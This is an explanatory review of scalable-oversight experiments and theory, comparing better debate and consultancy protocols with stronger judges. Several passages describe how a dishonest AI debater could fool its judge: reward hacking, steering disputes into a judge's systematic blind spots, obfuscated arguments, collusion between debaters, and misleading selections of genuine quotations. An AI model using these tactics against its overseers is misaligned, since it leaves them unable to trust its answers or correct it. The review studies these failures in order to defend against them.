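# Better oversight protocols or stronger judges: which has raised accuracy more in experiments

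## Protocols, judges and how their effect on accuracy is measured

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let a weaker supervisor accurately judge the work of a stronger AI system. The need for them arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell true answers from false ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. The same problem arises when the rater is a language model weaker than the one being trained, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect to happen as each generation of models oversees the next (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Reward hacking occurs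 when the trained model learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

Researchers can try to make verdicts more accurate by changing the protocol or by finding a better judge. The protocol is the set of rules for the exchange the judge sees, covering who speaks, in what order, for which side and with what evidence. The judge is the person or model that gives the final verdict. The best-known protocol is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and note that experiments since then have had mixed results. The experiments are hard to compare because they often differ in task and judge as well as in protocol.

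### One question under several protocols

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes an example debate about a science-fiction story from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset on long stories. The question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. The judge has not read the story and must choose between two answers, both of which describe her as the friend and neighbour of another character, Eddie. In answer A, which is correct, she goes prospecting with him, they find no radioactivity and they eat lunch. In answer B, they hike through the hills behind the college while he teaches her about isotopes.

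An unaided judge sees only the question and the two answers. Papers also call this the "naive" judge or "direct question answering". On questions of this sort, Khan and colleagues' unaided human judges scored 60% and their unaided language-model judge scored 48%, where chance is 50%.

In the debate, two copies of one model had access to the full story. The debater for B quoted a genuine passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. The debater for A replied with a line in which Teena's mother asks Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is, and pointed out that this conversation takes place at dinner, after the hike. The human judge chose A with 85% confidence. The judge could not read the story, so software compared each quotation with it, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked exact matches as verified. Without that mark, the judge could not have told a real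 passage from an invented one.

In consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions it. Without the debater for A, a consultant for B would still produce the isotope passage, and the judge would have to think to ask when the conversation took place. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and intended it as a worst-case version of RLHF. It also resembles everyday chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

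Ordinary consultancy assigns the AI system the wrong answer half the time, which is a severe handicap, and several designs reduce or remove it. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. In double consultancy, the judge reads two one-sided cases written independently, so comparing it with debate measures how much replies help. A critic is a model that assesses whether a proposed answer is wrong and explains why. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let their critic agree with the proposed answer if it found nothing to object to. They compared this critic with open consultancy because, they argued, forcing a model to defend a false answer makes ordinary consultancy artificially easy to beat.

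### Hidden-text tasks and visible tasks

People worry about a judge overseeing a system more capable than any human, but in that case there is no answer key for measuring the judge's accuracy. Experimenters therefore usually use an approach called sandwiching, which Julian Michael described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. They give non-experts an AI system and a protocol, then test whether the non-experts become as accurate as experts, who can supply the right answers. This requires a judge weaker than the debaters, and there are two common ways to get one.

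In a hidden-text task, such as Teena's story, the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. In a visible task, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used both kinds of task, on nine datasets with 128 questions each. Their hidden-text tasks included QuALITY, and their visible tasks covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They used GPQA, a dataset of very hard science questions, in both forms, once with an explanatory article that only the debaters could read and once with no article.

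Hiding text from the judge lets the experimenter use the best model available as the judge and still have a gap between judge and debaters, which is one reason Khan and colleagues preferred it. When the judge can see the whole task, the gap depends on which models the experimenter pairs, and its size varies widely. Elasky and colleagues paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, which solved 12.5%. On programming problems, they paired a Qwen model that solved 73.7% with a smaller one that solved 65.2%. Carro and colleagues chose their pairs by benchmark leaderboards, which they acknowledge is a limited measure of the gap.

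There are good reasons to expect a result from one kind of task not to hold in the other. The most obvious is that the debaters do different work. In a hidden-text task they bring the judge facts, and a debate can raise accuracy just by showing it the right passage. In a visible task the judge already has the facts, so the debaters have to improve its reasoning. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gains on QuALITY come from retrieving evidence this way and owe little to better checking. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and call missing information a poor proxy for missing ability, because a well-informed judge can still fall for a lie too sophisticated for it to follow.

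A judge without access to the story has to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge given a mathematics problem can solve it alone and ignore them. A capable judge's unaided accuracy in mathematics therefore starts well above 50%, which leaves the protocol less to add. Mathematics also has no easy equivalent of the quotation checker, because matching text can show that a sentence is in a story but not that a step in a proof is valid.

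Khan and colleagues found that, on general-knowledge and mathematics questions, models trained to be honest often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. If the debater on the wrong side always concedes, the judge scores 100%, but the protocol is still worthless for questions whose answers nobody knows. Debaters conceded less when defending plausible wrong answers about a long story, because they had enough to quote.

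In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison, judges were more accurate with debate than unaided on tasks where the source text was hidden from them, but results were mixed on tasks where nothing was hidden. A large gain on QuALITY, a hidden-text task, is therefore little evidence of how much the same protocol would help a weak judge evaluate a proof.

### Debater strength and fair comparisons

The judge's accuracy also depends on how well the debaters argue. Khan and colleagues measured this by persuasiveness, meaning how often judges pick a debater's side when the debater argues for right and wrong answers equally often. From these win rates they calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

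1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

To get stronger debaters without training them, the researchers relied mainly on best-of-N, which samples N arguments and keeps the one a model rates most persuasive. On a scale where plain Claude 2.1 is zero, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5 was rated −60, both with N = 16. Under the rating formula, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between the two. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, though the effect was smaller across their wider set of tasks.

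If a laboratory replaces the judge and the debaters with newer models at the same time and accuracy goes up, nobody can tell which replacement caused the increase. To test a new judge fairly, researchers need to keep the transcripts fixed. Khan and colleagues did this by showing identical transcripts for 400 questions to judges ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo. A fair test of a new protocol keeps the judge and the debaters fixed, and ideally the amount of reading too. In the same experiments, each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a lone consultant up to 300, so that the judge never had more to read under one protocol than the other.

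Fixed transcripts may still favor one judge, because best-of-N selects the arguments that one particular model rates highest. In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, that model was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the strongest judge. When they used GPT-4-Base to select the arguments instead, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate on the resulting debates. Some of the selecting model's lead over other judges may therefore come from transcripts that suit it rather than from skill.

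Protocols in which the judge asks questions raise another difficulty, because changing the judge changes the questions and therefore the transcript. Khan and colleagues addressed this with what they called static consultancy, in which GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person who had taken no part read the finished exchange and gave the verdict.

### Judge accuracy and performance gap recovered

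Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. This number can mislead, especially when the judge tends to agree with the consultant. In ordinary consultancy, the experimenter runs each question twice, with the consultant arguing first for the right answer and then for a wrong one, and averages the two results, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the right answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88%.

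The same problem arises whenever a judge approves or rejects a single proposed answer. A judge who approved every solution from the Qwen model that solved 73.7% of its programming problems would be right about 74% of the time but would never catch an error. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each score combines the share of those answers the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict. The judge who approves everything gets 0.85 on correct answers and zero on incorrect ones, for an average of 0.42.

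Measuring a debate's effect on accuracy requires the judge's accuracy before the debate as well as after it. Carro and colleagues asked every judge for an answer first, then showed the debate and asked again. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, in one condition, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The model still finished with higher accuracy than the people, so the final figures alone would suggest that debate had helped it more.

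Raw gains in points are hard to compare between judges who start in different places, and for hidden-text tasks many researchers use a second measure. Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the unaided judge and a fully informed judge that a protocol closes:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − unaided) / (fully informed − unaided)

A protocol's effect can be measured as the share it closes of the accuracy gap between an unaided judge and a fully informed one, meaning the same judge with the story to read. Khan and colleagues' language-model judge scored 48% unaided, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% with the text. Debate therefore closed 27.6 of the 44.5 percentage points, or 62%, close to the 60% they report. A value of 0% means that the protocol added nothing, and 100% means that it raised accuracy as much as giving the judge the text.

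"Performance gap recovered" has other meanings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defined it for a strong model trained on a weak model's labels. The floor is the weak model's own accuracy, the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on true labels, and no judge reads an argument. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training study measures the accuracy of the trained model instead of the judge. Its floor is the peak accuracy reached by training on the verdicts of a judge who sees no critique (72.6%), and its ceiling is the accuracy reached by training against an answer key (77.3%). Debate training reached 74.7%, which the study reports as 45% of the gap. That is an improvement of about two percentage points, whereas the 60% in Khan and colleagues' study is an improvement of nearly 28 points.

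A ratio like this is also unreliable when the gap is small, and it is meaningless if the supposed ceiling is below the floor. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), for example, a weak model scored 89.4% on one dataset where the strong model's ceiling was 89.1%, and the entry for the gap recovered is blank. In visible tasks, no text is withheld from the judge, so there is no fully informed judge to set a ceiling, and researchers instead report gains in points of accuracy or of a score such as macro-F1.

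### Complements and substitutes

Even if a better protocol and a better judge each raise accuracy, using both may not deliver the two gains in full. The two changes are complements if each adds more when the other is present, and substitutes if each adds less. An experimenter needs accuracy for all four combinations of judge and protocol to tell which they are. The figures in this table are invented.

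| Invented figures | Plain protocol | Better protocol | Gain from protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 55% | 68% | 13 points |
| Strong judge | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Gain from judge | 15 points | 10 points | |

The better protocol adds 13 points for the weak judge and 8 for the strong one, so a better protocol and a stronger judge look like substitutes. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial tests two drugs at once. The standard formula, given in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, takes the result with both treatments, subtracts the result with each alone, and adds the result with neither. Here that is 78 − 70 − 68 + 55 = −5, and it would be zero if the gains added up.

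Measured by the share of errors it removes, the protocol helps both judges almost equally. It cuts the weak judge's error rate from 45% to 32%, removing 29% of the errors, and the strong judge's from 30% to 22%, removing 27%. If it had removed the same 29% for both, the strong judge would have reached 78.7% accuracy, close to the 78% in the table. By this measure, the strong judge gains fewer percentage points because it had fewer errors to remove.

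Performance gap recovered can reverse the conclusion even when the four accuracies stay the same. Suppose both judges score 90% when fully informed, which is another invented figure. The protocol then closes 13 of 35 points for the weak judge, or 37%, and 8 of 20 for the strong one, or 40%, so the two changes look like mild complements. With a ceiling of 100%, the measure is identical to the share of errors removed, and the changes look like very mild substitutes again.

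A claim that protocols and judges can substitute for one another has to state the scale used and roughly how close the strong judge already is to its ceiling. A judge at 95% accuracy cannot gain 13 points, because only 5 remain. No single scale is the correct one. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Points of accuracy are useful for finding out how many more verdicts will be right. The share of errors removed is better for testing whether a protocol works the same way for judges of different strength.

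*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains the rule from measurement theory that some rescaling will remove an interaction unless the lines on a graph of the four results cross. If a protocol helps one judge and harms another, no rescaling can remove the interaction, because rescaling cannot turn a loss into a gain. Kenton and colleagues saw something like this on visible tasks in 2024, where debate made their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate than it was when answering alone, but made GPT-3.5 more accurate.

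Sample size matters more for the interaction than for a simple comparison, because the interaction combines four uncertain numbers. With 400 separate questions for each cell of the invented table, the weak judge's gain of 13 points has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it is almost four standard errors from zero. The interaction of −5 points has a standard error of about 4.6. Putting the same questions to all four combinations usually reduces the interaction's standard error, but with only 128 separate questions per cell it rises to about 8.

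## Theoretical models of when a protocol can make up for a weak judge

An experiment with a few hundred questions per condition may be too small to show whether a better protocol and a stronger judge are complements or substitutes, so it helps to work out beforehand which to expect. Theorists have proposed several models, which give different answers mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how judges go wrong.

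### Settling one small step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 so that a judge could decide questions too large for that judge to work through. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A false answer to a large question has to rest on at least one false smaller claim, and an opponent who finds that claim can turn the debate to it. Any defense of the smaller claim must also rest on something false. The dispute keeps shrinking until the judge can check what is left.

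Suppose a debater misstates the total of 1,024 numbers. The opponent asks for the subtotal of each half. If the two subtotals add up to the stated total, at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one and asks for the subtotals of its halves. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023.

Here accuracy depends almost entirely on the protocol, as long as the judge can add two numbers. A judge who can add a thousand does no better, and the protocol doesn't help one who can't add two. Jiang and colleagues note that the 2018 paper left open whether people are good enough judges for real debates, where the last step may be harder to check than a sum.

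### Experts who can change their minds

In a debate, both sides must hold their positions to the end, so the judge always has to choose between them. Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol they call disagreement resolution, in which two AI experts try to agree on an answer themselves. The experts start with different answers, one of which is correct. In each round, both look for the crux, the premise or step where their arguments diverge, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds.

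The experts can agree on the truth, agree on the wrong answer, or stay divided. If we leave out two small error terms, the model says that

judge accuracy ≈ P(agree on the truth) + P(stay divided) × q

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the experts are still divided. Agreement on the wrong answer adds nothing, because the model assumes that the judge goes along with it.

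Suppose the experts agree on the right answer 62% of the time, agree on the wrong answer 36% of the time, and disagree the other 2%. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the experts disagree. A judge who guesses has q = 0.5, so accuracy is 62 + 1 = 63.0%. Raising q to 0.9 increases accuracy to 63.8%. In a debate, the experts always disagree, so accuracy equals q.

| Invented figures | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Gain from resolution |
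|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with q = 0.5 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 13.0 points |
| Judge with q = 0.9 | 90.0% | 63.8% | −26.2 points |
| Gain from judge | 40.0 points | 0.8 points | |

Disagreement resolution helps the weak judge and hurts the strong one, and no change of scale can remove that reversal. The two protocols are equally accurate at q = 62/98, or about 63%, which is also the share of the experts' agreements that are correct. A judge with a higher q does better by hearing the debate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, judges averaged 49.2% with debate, so in the model they were no better than guessing and would have lost little accuracy by deferring to the experts.

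Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a weak enough judge, disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate, as long as the experts are reasonably calibrated, meaning roughly that their confidence matches how often they are right. For a judge who guesses, the condition is that the experts agree on the truth more often than on a falsehood.

Judge skill has a small effect in this model partly because the model assumes that judges adopt any consensus. If judges could overrule a consensus, their skill would also matter when the experts agree. Suppose a better judge could spot a quarter of the false agreements in the example and switch to the other answer. That would add 9 points, far more than the 0.8 points the formula allows. If the same judge also wrongly overturned a tenth of the true agreements, it would lose 6.2 of those points.

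Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are sincere, follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest expert would leave debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable, but this seems too generous to disagreement resolution. There, a dishonest expert can hold its position until the honest one gives in, and the judge then hears both give the same false answer, whereas debate keeps the honest expert arguing. Two dishonest experts could also agree on a lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that once one debater's gain is no longer the other's loss, both have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

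### Checks with a known error rate

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, presents a model that does not require an honest AI system. A person questions one system about one claim and counts an answer as evidence only if it passes a check they carry out. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed to reach a preset threshold, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out.

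Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system answers. In one of the paper's examples, an organizer reviews a conference schedule with J requirements by checking one at random. A schedule with a conflict fails this check with probability at least 1/J, which is little protection when J is large. With 20 requirements and one conflict, a random check misses the conflict 95% of the time. The organizer would need 59 independent random checks to bring that chance below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be quicker.

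Random checks save more effort when each one tests the whole claim. Freivalds' check does this for the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Each run passes a false product at most half the time, so a false product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent runs.

The judge still matters, because people make mistakes when they carry out checks, and a careless judge cannot make up for those mistakes just by checking more. A reviewer who overlooks one failed check in ten raises the chance of accepting a false product from 50% to 55% with one check, and from 3% to 5% with five. Mistakes can also lead the judge to reject a true claim, which has to pass every round. If each round is judged correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes five rounds about 90% of the time but passes 59 rounds only about 30% of the time.

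Splitting a review into small checks can still help if each check becomes much easier. The paper models a person's reliability as depending on effort, expertise and the mental load of the check, with fatigue limiting the number of rounds. In its matrix example, five small checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. But the mental loads in that example are assumed, and the paper also cites less encouraging results from 2020 experiments with people, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

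The harder problem is finding checks with a known error rate. Such checks exist for schedules and matrix products, but it is difficult to see how to build one for a question such as whether a research plan is safe. A language model can act as the checker only if somebody can bound its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy is used to defend it.

### Errors that a debater can seek out

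Jiang and colleagues assume that a judge with no skill picks the right side half the time, but a judge with a consistent bias can do worse. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge an AI debate about a detective story. Rhetoric meant to exploit biases, such as padding or jargon, moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one language-model judge, so such rhetoric may have a smaller effect in general. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

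A protocol can limit the harm from a judge's random mistakes by asking again and averaging the answers, but this does not help with systematic errors, which a debater can seek out. Geoffrey Irving discussed this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask. Debaters trained to win may learn to steer their disputes toward strange questions, most of which fall within that 1%. The judge's 99% accuracy on normal questions is then a poor guide to accuracy at the end of a debate.

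Irving's partial remedy builds the judge's errors into the rules of the debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a small fraction of the possible questions in advance and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong on any set of questions that small.

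This protects against errors without anyone having to know where they are, but someone still has to decide how to measure the fraction. If it is measured over normal questions, the debaters can still move to abnormal ones. One commenter objected that the questions bearing on any one dispute may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could rewrite all of them, leaving Alice unable to prove anything. Another asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no answer key. Someone replied that the judge could be compared with larger teams of experts who take more time.

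According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

The arithmetic of voting shows why the jury has to be diverse. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 71% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, less often than a single judge. A debater who finds a question that most of the jury gets wrong therefore gains from the vote. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so adding more copies offers little protection. Three judges with entirely different blind spots would do much better, since if a trick fooled one, the other two would outvote that judge.

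### Flaws that nobody can find

Even an unbiased judge can reach the wrong verdict if the debaters cannot find the false step in an argument. The sum of 1,024 numbers was an easy case, because an opponent who adds up each half can see which subtotal is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a harder case, known as obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a false step that neither debater can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge which step is wrong.

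A dishonest debater might make an argument with 1,000 steps, each of which looks 99.9% likely to be right. The opponent has to pick one step to dispute and will almost certainly pick a sound one. The judge examines that step, correctly finds nothing wrong, and declares the dishonest debater the winner. A stronger judge would do better only if it could work through the whole argument, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

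*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the protocol so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without faulting any particular step.

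In the same example, raising every estimate from 99.9% to 100% would raise the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for the new protocol holds only for arguments whose conclusions barely change when the estimates change this slightly. An honest prover therefore has to find a more stable argument, and some true claims may not have one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists two further problems among its open questions: the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and nobody has shown that it can block questions chosen to exploit a systematic human bias.

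A fix for obfuscated arguments does not remove the need for a good judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements for debate to reward the right behavior.

### Predictions for experiments

In Jiang and colleagues' formula, the value of a better judge depends on how often the experts stay divided. Researchers can test this by showing the same finished transcripts to judges of different strength. Where the experts agreed, all the judges should be about equally accurate. If stronger judges do noticeably better on those transcripts, they are catching cases where the experts agreed on a wrong answer, and the formula understates their value. The formula also predicts that debate becomes more accurate than disagreement resolution once a judge picks the right side more often than the experts' agreements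 are correct.

The 2018 argument suggests that extra rounds should help a weak judge more than a strong one, if they narrow the dispute to something the weak judge can check. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their 2026 training study and found that extra debate turns then helped more. A judge too weak to check even the final step should gain nothing from extra rounds.

If debaters can seek out a judge's systematic errors, training them against a fixed judge should lower its accuracy on their debates, even if its accuracy on ordinary questions stays the same. A jury of similar judges should be misled by the same arguments, and a mixed jury by fewer of them. The protocol and the judge would then be complements, because the skill an honest debater uses to direct the judge to the decisive step also helps a dishonest debater exploit the judge's blind spot.

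Obfuscated arguments would produce a different pattern. Making a judge better at checking single steps should raise accuracy when arguments are short enough for an opponent to find the flaw, but should make little difference when they are very long. For very long arguments, only a different protocol or a judge that can follow the whole argument should help.

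## Experiments on verified quotations and access to the source text

In the example of the 1,024 numbers, the dispute narrowed to a single number that the judge could look up. In hidden-text tasks, the judge cannot do this because they are not allowed to read the story. Instead, experimenters supply a quotation checker like the one in the debate about Teena.

### How the checker works

When Michael and colleagues ran debates between people in 2023, their website highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow. Ansh Radhakrishnan built a version for language models at Anthropic and described it in a progress update that autumn. It has four steps:

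1. The debater puts each passage it quotes between special tags.
2. Software searches the story for an exact match.
3. The software changes the tags to label the passage "verified" or "unverified".
4. The judge reads the argument, with instructions to trust only verified passages. A passage in ordinary quotation marks gets no label and deserves no trust either.

The search checks only wording, not meaning, so a debater that miscopies a word gets the same label as one that invents a whole passage. In a sample debate in the Anthropic update, the question is where a character called Dan took another called Blote, and the right answer is a prison. The debater for that answer quoted a passage in which their machine passes through a barred door and Dan says, "This is where they do time," but the software marked it unverified. The debater for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, had verified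 passages in which Dan finds a firm called Time, Incorporated in a directory. A judge who followed the instructions had to discount the best evidence for the right answer.

Khan and colleagues used the same labels in 2024, and the labels affected the debaters' behavior as well as the judge's. Debaters saw the labels in later rounds and had instructions to point out when an opponent had offered no direct quotations. In best-of-N sampling, the software labeled the quotations before the rating model picked the most persuasive argument, which put arguments built on fake passages at a disadvantage. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones than weaker debaters did.

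A debater allowed to quote without limit could show the judge the whole story. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Radhakrishnan set no limit, but the debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training.

In Radhakrishnan's setup, an untrained judge scored 67.2% without seeing any arguments and 73.1% after reading one argument for each answer. That gain of about 6 points is smaller than the nearly 28 points in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap, but Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's arguments, and the judge already scored well above chance without any arguments.

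### Quotations alone, arguments alone, or both

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running three versions of debate and consultancy, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The debaters or consultant could use only quotations in one version, only arguments in their own words in another, and both in the third. Under both protocols, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

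Free prose helps the debater defending the wrong answer because the software checks only the text inside the tags. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly, so each story clearly supports one answer. A debater limited to quotations has to defend the other answer with a text that mostly contradicts it. With free prose, that debater can also make false claims to the judge about who is speaking, when, and what the speaker meant. The debater defending the right answer gains less from free prose because the passages already favor its answer.

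Honest debaters also need to make points in their own words. In the debate about Teena, the decisive point was that a conversation took place at dinner, after the hike. The software had verified the quoted line from the conversation, but the judge had only the debater's word for when it happened. Michael and colleagues' website helped judges somewhat with this by listing all the quotations in the order they appear in the story.

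Khan and colleagues kept both quotations and prose in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read and because it is closer to how people use language models. Their language-model judges were therefore probably less accurate than they would have been with quotations alone.

The three-way test does not show how much the labels contribute, because the version without quotations removed both the passages and the labels. Khan and colleagues tested the labels separately on 150 questions by keeping the arguments fixed and changing the labels. With their first instructions to the judge, changing whose quotations were labeled "verified" made almost no difference. With stricter instructions, accuracy was high when they relabeled the quotations of the debater arguing for the wrong answer as unverified, and low when they did the same to the debater arguing for the right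 answer. Even so, language-model judges sometimes still accepted unverified quotations.

The checker and the judge therefore complement each other, at least among the weakest judges. Labels don't help a judge that ignores them, but here a few lines of instruction were enough to get the judge to use them.

### Genuine passages that mislead

An exact match proves only that the words are in the story. In another of the Anthropic samples, a debater twice quotes a line in which a character called Johnny laughs, each time as the reaction to a different event, and the software verifies the quotation both times.

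*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family is traveling through space. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and quotes a woman who hopes to build up a community and have many babies. The other says they want to make money, and quotes a grandfather boasting that he made a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, but at least one is used to support a false answer. Each debater then accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation, a dispute that a string search cannot settle.

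Two papers examine how true statements can mislead a judge. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that a careful selection of fragments can shift a model's judgment. In invented worlds where the experimenters knew every fact, models responded to misleading selections much as they did to selections that established the claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an overseer may verify the right statement and still accept an interpretation that the AI system chose strategically. In a debate, the other side can quote what the selection left out, but only if it finds the omitted text.

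### Why judges reached the wrong verdict

Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from human judges, of which 161 were wrong. To find out why, they read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debate | Wrong verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
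| The side with the right answer chose its quotations poorly | 67% | 13% |
| The debater with the right answer did not respond adequately to its opponent | 26% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread or overlooked something | 25% | 11% |
| The right answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer | – | 74% |

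In many of the debates, a debater never used a line from the story that proved the right answer or refuted the opponent. Other debaters repeated a quotation from an earlier round. These lapses mattered because judges relied heavily on the quotations. Of the 16 judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on them. The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, many from a university debating team, had the same trouble. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in that study, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

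A better judge would help with the quarter of wrong debate verdicts that involved inattention. It would help much less with the 67% that involved poorly chosen quotations, since no judge can weigh a passage that neither debater quotes. But Khan and colleagues analyzed only the wrong verdicts, so if debaters also chose quotations poorly in many of the debates that judges got right, poor quotation explains less than the 67% suggests.

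### The same judge with the whole story

Khan and colleagues' language-model judge scored 75.6% after debate and 92.5% with the full text, so giving it the story would have removed more than two thirds of the errors that remained after debate. They did not run this comparison with people. They cite earlier annotators who scored 89% with the text, and expect that to be a lower bound for the questions they selected, which were easier to settle.

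The judge of a debate read at most 900 words, while a typical story runs to about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. The judge's lower accuracy may have less to do with how much of the story was missing than with which parts were chosen. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked language-model judges to find errors in text that other models had written from a source. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, a judge found 98% as many errors as it did with all of it. In that experiment, nobody with a stake in the verdict chose the 11%. The relevant text is also easier to find in their task, since the sentence that refutes a claim often resembles it, whereas Khan and colleagues avoided questions that a reader could answer from very little context.

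Kumar and colleagues also compared the gain from showing the judge the source text with the gain from using a better judge. On one benchmark, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on sound and on faulty items) of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Access to the source raised balanced accuracy by around 20 points, while the choice of judge changed it by about 2 points with or without the source. On this evidence the two gains are roughly additive, though price is a crude measure of how good a judge is.

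### A better procedure or just more information?

Results on tasks with no hidden text give some support to Elasky and colleagues' suspicion that debate on QuALITY works partly by retrieving evidence. Khan and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of ten ordinary benchmarks. A Claude 2 judge gained nothing from GPT-4 debaters either.

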